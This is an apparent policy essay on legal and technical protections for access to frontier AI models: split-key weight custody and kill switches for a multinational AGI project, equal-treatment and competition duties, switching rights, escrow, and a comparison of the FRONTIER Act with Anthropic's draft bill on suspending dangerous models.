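Every shared facility is on some country's territory. In 1943, the United States and Britain agreed at Quebec to work together on the atomic bomb and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. British scientists joined the project in America. After the war, Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets with other countries, and Britain had to build its own bomb. The United States could end the sharing without force because the laboratories and most of the staff were already under its law.

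An AI project could lose its foreign members in the same way. The June 2026 order required a licence even for Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order to a project in the United States could lock out most of the partners' scientists in a day. CERN has better legal protection because its agreements with Switzerland and France bar their authorities from entering its premises without permission. An AI laboratory could ask for a similar treaty, which would help against an overreaching official but do little to stop a government willing to break it.

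Forethought therefore adds technical protections to its proposed AGI project. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States. The weights would be encrypted and divided among the nine founders, and six of them would be needed to unlock a copy. The United States would have over half the votes but only one of the nine pieces. If it seized the American data centres, the other eight founders could still restore the model elsewhere.

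This protects a stored copy much better than one in use. The chips need the weights in a usable form to answer questions, and a host that controls the building may be able to extract them. Abecassis and colleagues note that better hardware security could make such interference much more difficult. Even then, encryption wouldn't protect what the model's developers know. If an American company had developed the model, its staff could probably help the US government build another.

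The data centres would also have kill switches that all the founders could reach. If any founder could use one alone, the host would find it hard to keep a seized site running, but each founder could also shut down the whole project. If each of the nine had an independent 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake or as a threat, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6% a year. If two founders had to act together, and each still had a 1% chance of being willing, the chance of a needless shutdown would fall to about 0.3%. Requiring two seems a sensible compromise if the switches work without the host's cooperation and the host doesn't find and disable them first.

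If the host country seized a CERN-style laboratory with one main site, the other members would lose the machine and perhaps the team. They could keep using its existing models if the laboratory had already published them or given each member a copy. In a federation, the other members would lose only the site in the host's territory and could continue with the rest, but they would have less computing power in normal times than a single-site laboratory would provide.

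But spreading the sites helps only if they can run without the host. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their laboratory would in practice need American chips. If the United States became hostile, whether or not it was the host, it could refuse to sell replacement chips to any site outside its territory. The Netherlands could retaliate, since the Dutch company ASML makes machines that are currently irreplaceable in producing advanced chips. This threat might deter a seizure better than a kill switch, but only if the Dutch government were willing to carry it out against an ally.

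## Legal duties that limit a gatekeeper's power

Few customers of an AI company can retaliate against it, as the Dutch government could against the United States. A school or a small business has to rely on rules that somebody else enforces. Older industries have long had such rules, and five kinds could apply to whoever grants access to AI:

| Instrument | What triggers it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
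| Equal treatment | Offering a service to the public | The same terms for customers in the same position |
| Competition law | Market power or a merger | Not shutting out rivals |
| Switching rights | A customer's request to leave | Help with moving data by a deadline |
| Continuity terms | Withdrawal or bankruptcy | Notice, or a copy that somebody else can run |
| Multi-provider purchasing | The buyer's own policy | Contracts with at least two independent suppliers |

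### Equal treatment on railways and telephone lines

In the 1870s, American railways gave Standard Oil secret discounts that smaller refiners couldn't get. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 made railways publish their rates and forbade unjust discrimination between customers, though secret discounts continued until later laws toughened the penalties. Telephone companies came under a similar duty. AT&T refused to connect many independent companies to its long-distance lines until 1913, when it agreed to under antitrust pressure.

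Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* for treating AI in the same tradition. They find that parts of the AI supply chain are highly concentrated and attribute this to the technology itself. In an earlier brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), they argue that such concentration can threaten national security and resilience as well as investment and innovation. Brookings calls for nondiscriminatory access to data, computing power and models, and compares this with the early internet, where anyone could use the technical standards to launch a product.

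An equal-treatment duty would be harder to enforce for AI than for freight. A refiner can check how much oil arrived, but a customer of a hosted model can't easily tell whether it got as much computing power per request as its competitor. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable would have given some AI researchers worse answers at the same price. A useful duty would have to cover quality as well as price, and a regulator would need the provider's logs to enforce it. The duty also would not cover a withdrawal that affects all customers equally, as the June 2026 shutdown of Fable did.

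### A small security firm and a large bank

A duty to treat customers equally prevents a provider from choosing among them, which safety screening requires it to do. Railways have dealt with a milder form of this conflict. American railways have to carry chlorine, a poisonous gas, for customers who follow the safety rules, and in 2009 federal regulators rejected Union Pacific's attempt to avoid some long shipments. The conflict is milder because the rules apply to the cargo and the tank car, so the railway doesn't have to judge the customer's character.

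A hacking model fits this approach less well, because the danger depends heavily on who is using it. The law could still require providers to treat users in the same risk class equally. A provider would publish what users in each class may do and what an applicant must show to join it, and would admit everyone who showed it.

Suppose a bank with $10 billion in yearly revenue gets a model that can find and exploit software flaws, but the provider refuses a 12-person security firm with revenue of $2 million. The firm tests the networks of clinics and local utilities at their request. Whether the refusal is lawful would depend on the reason:

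| Provider's reason | Is refusal allowed? |
|---|---|
| Somebody recently broke into the firm's systems and it hasn't fixed the weakness | Yes, if the provider would refuse a bank for the same reason |
| The firm tests other people's networks, while the bank tests its own | No, but the provider could put the firm in a stricter class |
| The firm has no round-the-clock security team | Only if no cheaper safeguard works as well |
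| Vetting such a small customer isn't worth the cost | No, if the firm offers to pay for the vetting |
| The firm competes with the provider's own security service | No |

The requirement for a security team is the hardest case. A team that costs $400,000 a year would take 0.004% of the bank's revenue and 20% of the firm's. The rule therefore excludes nearly every small firm, even though it looks neutral. The provider might control the risk just as well by letting the firm use the model only in a locked environment and only against networks whose owners have given permission. An independent reviewer would have to decide quickly whether that was good enough, because a firm that wins its appeal after six months has lost any head start over attackers. The firm should get limited access during the appeal if the provider can supervise it.

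The provider could also define the classes to suit itself. If it created a class for "banks with more than $100 billion in assets", it could treat those banks equally and still exclude everyone else. The law would have to require the criteria for each class to relate to risk.

Even if the classes are fair, admitting everyone who qualifies leaves the total number of holders uncontrolled. For a tool that can design pathogens, a thousand careful holders may together be too risky. A regulator could cap the number and draw lots among qualified applicants. That would preserve equal treatment by giving each applicant an equal chance, but it would be a poor way to choose among vaccine laboratories of very different ability. For a cyber model that helps people repair networks, published classes without a cap seem workable.

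### Competition law and the cloud partnerships

Competition law can sometimes force a company to share something its rivals can't do without. In 1912 the US Supreme Court ordered a group of railways that controlled the bridges and terminals at St Louis to admit other railways on fair terms. Lower courts later developed a test for such cases, which requires that a monopolist controls the facility, a competitor can't reasonably duplicate it, the monopolist has refused access, and sharing is feasible. But in 2004 the Supreme Court said it had never recognised this doctrine, which makes it a weak basis for a lawsuit.

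A frontier model would probably fail the test as long as several companies have similar ones. Cloud computing is a better candidate, since Brookings reports that three companies control about two-thirds of it. Even then, the test protects competitors, so it wouldn't help a hospital that lost access to a model.

Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* describes two ways in which companies that dominate chips, cloud computing or operating systems could come to dominate AI too. In "input foreclosure", they withhold supplies such as computing power from a rival developer. In "customer foreclosure", they keep the rival from reaching buyers, for example through an operating system that favours their own assistant.

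Cloud companies may not need to refuse anyone service if they can invest in AI developers instead. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition authority, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of revenue or equity and some rights of consultation and control, and the developers had committed to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and could give the investors sensitive information about them.

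The report was a study, so it imposed no duties. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority decided it couldn't investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but hadn't gained control. A cloud company can therefore get some of the benefits of buying a developer without triggering merger law.

Campaigners want competition authorities to be bolder. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (Von Thun and Hanley, 2024) sets out a plan for using competition policy to keep AI open to all. The Open Markets Institute has urged the US government to work with other countries' authorities, and cites a joint statement on AI by American, British and European enforcers. The Mercatus Center, which favours free markets, argues in an antitrust primer that specific statutes deal with some harms better than antitrust law does. That is probably right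 for a customer whose provider has closed their account without explanation, because an antitrust case can take years and the customer mostly needs a reason and a quick appeal.

### Taking one's data elsewhere

Mobile phone customers in many countries can keep their number when they switch companies, which removes one reason to stay with a bad one. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, does something similar for cloud customers. They can't be required to give more than two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for switching.

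These rules probably cover much hosted AI, but they don't remove the largest obstacles to leaving a provider. Marciniak points out that customers also adapt their workflows, security processes and staff skills to one provider. A company that has trained a provider's model further on its own records could take those records with it but would normally have to leave the trained model behind.

A better alternative reduces a customer's loss under the earlier measure of dependence, just as easier switching does. Data rights are useful, but a good competitor can easily help the customer more.

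### Notice periods and weights in escrow

A contract can require notice before the provider withdraws a model. Suppose a customer needs 60 days to move, and the service is worth 100 a year. Without notice, the customer loses about 16 in missed service. With 30 days' notice it loses about 8, and with 60 it loses only the cost of moving. Notice periods are common for business services, and they suit a provider that retires an old model to save money. They are unsuitable when a model has begun helping people attack hospitals, so a contract could allow immediate suspension for safety reasons, as long as the provider had to explain it afterwards and refund the unused time.

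Software buyers can also protect themselves through escrow. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which gives it to the customers if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. An AI developer could deposit a model's weights and the software that runs them.

However, giving a frontier model's weights to thousands of customers would be close to publishing them, and few customers would have enough chips to run the model. It would be safer to transfer the model to another hosting company, which could keep the filters and monitoring in place. Similarly, when a household energy supplier fails in Britain, the regulator moves its customers to another supplier. More than two million households kept their gas and electricity this way after a wave of failures that began in 2021.

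Escrow protects customers much better against a developer's bankruptcy than against a government order. An escrow company in the United States would have to obey the same government as the developer, and one abroad might need an export licence to receive the weights. An escrow clause would probably not have helped a foreign customer in June 2026.

### Buying from two providers

A large buyer can protect itself without new laws by dividing its work between suppliers. NASA paid both Boeing and SpaceX to develop capsules for its astronauts. When Boeing's capsule had thruster trouble in 2024, NASA brought it back empty and later flew the two astronauts it had carried up home with SpaceX.

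A second supplier helps less if the same event could stop both. Suppose two AI providers each have a 5% chance of a long interruption in any year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of both failing in the same year is 0.25%. If half of each provider's risk comes from a government order that would stop both, the chance is about 2.6%, or ten times as high. Two American providers therefore protect a European ministry much better against a price rise than against a US government order. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states keep an open-weight model as a hedge, which can serve as the second supplier.

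A second supplier costs money because staff have to test every important task on both models. The buyer should also send the second supplier some real work, since an unused backup may not work when needed. A national health service can afford this, but a village school would need someone to buy on its behalf.

### Two bills on suspending a model

These duties would do little to restrain a government, which can override a contract or order every supplier to stop. Citizens usually rely on other protections against officials, such as published criteria, written reasons, a right of appeal, an expiry date and court review. The June order had few of them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration had effectively forced major models to shut down without public explanation. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer warn in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown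 fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* that companies will delay new models if officials keep using export law in arbitrary and unexplained ways. The White House still has not published its framework for reviewing models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Two texts before American lawmakers would set formal rules for emergencies. The main one is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The other is a 37-page draft that Anthropic circulated privately and Politico published on 16 October. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, notes that the draft never mentions Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, has since defended it as Anthropic's own proposal.

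Both concern imminent risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. They differ mainly in who decides:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Length of the first suspension | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| When a court examines the evidence | After a final order | Before any order |
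| What the court asks | Whether the order is arbitrary or unlawful | Whether Commerce has proved its case |
| Outside evaluators | Commerce licenses them | They certify themselves |
| Computing threshold for a frontier model | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. If the evidence supports the order, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it any number of times, each time with a new written finding. Orders can cover a company's internal use of a model, which almost no other rule on access does.

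Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, the users and the public.

### Objections to Anthropic's draft

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft requires the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but doesn't mention the harm from leaving it available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expects evaluators without licensing standards to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't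 depend on the result. That condition doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time.

Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, even though the draft would override state laws that might do so. But he prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. He also thinks the draft shows a company trying to protect itself after a capricious government targeted it. Quartz (2026) reported that on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic called on Congress to let the government block or delay dangerous releases.

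Cimino's defence appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino says the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and that courts could act quickly in an emergency, as they do over dangerous workplaces. He accepts that the bar for using the power can't be so high that officials never use it. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

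Mowshowitz replies that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wants officials to stop the model first and argue about it later. A small calculation gives him some support. Suppose a needless shutdown costs W per day, leaving a dangerous model running costs D per day, and p is the chance that the officials are right. Stopping first does less harm when

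p > W / (W + D)

If D is 100 times W, stopping the model is better even if the officials have only a 1% chance of being right.

The same reasoning doesn't justify a long wait for a judge. After a few days, a court could review the evidence and keep a truly dangerous model switched off, so a longer wait mostly prolongs any mistakes. American workplace law already lets a court order an employer to stop before hearing the employer's side, but the order lasts at most five days. Neither text combines immediate action by the Secretary with a required court hearing within about a week, though a law that did so would answer much of both Mowshowitz's worry and Cimino's.

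### Objections to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act limits the Secretary's power least in the first 45 days, while an order is provisional. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order expire, a court may never rule on whether it was lawful. The Secretary can't simply issue another one on the same facts, but 45 days is a long time for customers to go without a model. The Secretary may also choose the official who runs the developer's hearing.

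The bill's evidence requirement also has a gap. The Secretary must apply any published methods for assessing the risk before making a final finding, but the section on emergency orders doesn't require the Secretary to publish any. Only the developer can request the hearing, so people who depend on a dominant provider have no hearing of their own. Marciniak argues that remedies have to work for those people. Anthropic's draft would at least require the court to consider their losses.

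The Act also lets the Secretary restrict access to a model for particular categories of people. An order could exclude foreigners, or everyone outside a list of approved companies. The section does not require equal treatment of the remaining users.

Other critics think the government would act too late. Fathom, a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants officials to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before an emergency. The bill also lets officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, which could become a problem if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

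The fiercest dispute is over whether federal law should override state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call (2026) that doing so would be a "generational mistake". He was criticising the broader June draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls that draft the best federal safety framework proposed by then, but thinks its sweeping override of state laws would make it harmful on balance. The FRONTIER Act would override only state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). States could still pass laws to protect children and consumers.

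The bill may not pass in any form. Sources told Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026) that only a separate Senate bill, then still in preparation, had a chance of passing before 2027.

### The June order under either bill

The shutdown of Fable and Mythos is a test of both texts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could have stopped the models just as quickly. The Act counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help isn't publicly available. Anthropic had found that weaker public models could produce the same exploit, so it might have won a hearing. But the decision could have taken 30 days, and the real shutdown lasted 19 days.

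The Secretary might also have avoided the Act. It bars all federal officials, including the president, from using other means to restrict a model on the grounds of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, and an official who gave that reason without claiming an imminent catastrophe could probably still use export law.

Anthropic's draft would have required Commerce to persuade a judge before suspending a model, and the government never published evidence that would clearly have been enough. Stanciuc reports that the draft also bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. But Cimino says the draft doesn't replace the government's export controls. If he is right, it might not have prevented the order Anthropic had most reason to fear.

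### Who can afford to comply

Legal duties can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. If a yearly audit costs $10 million, a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years would use about 0.3% of its budget on audits, while one that spends $100 million a year would use 10%. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this burden on small developers by requiring licensed verifiers only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, also likes that the act licenses competing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. But a threshold based on money exempts a small company even if its model is dangerous.

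An equal-treatment law for AI could use similar thresholds, so that a start-up with 50 customers wouldn't have to publish risk classes or run an appeals panel. A customer refused by a small provider would then have no remedy, but could usually find another provider.

The regulator can become a larger problem than the companies it regulates. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to restrain the railways, and in 1935 gave it power over who could start an interstate trucking business. Existing companies could object to new ones, and did so until Congress removed most of the restrictions in 1980. The largest AI developers would have the same reason to object to newcomers. A body that enforces equal treatment should therefore probably be able to examine how providers treat their customers, but not to decide who may become a provider.
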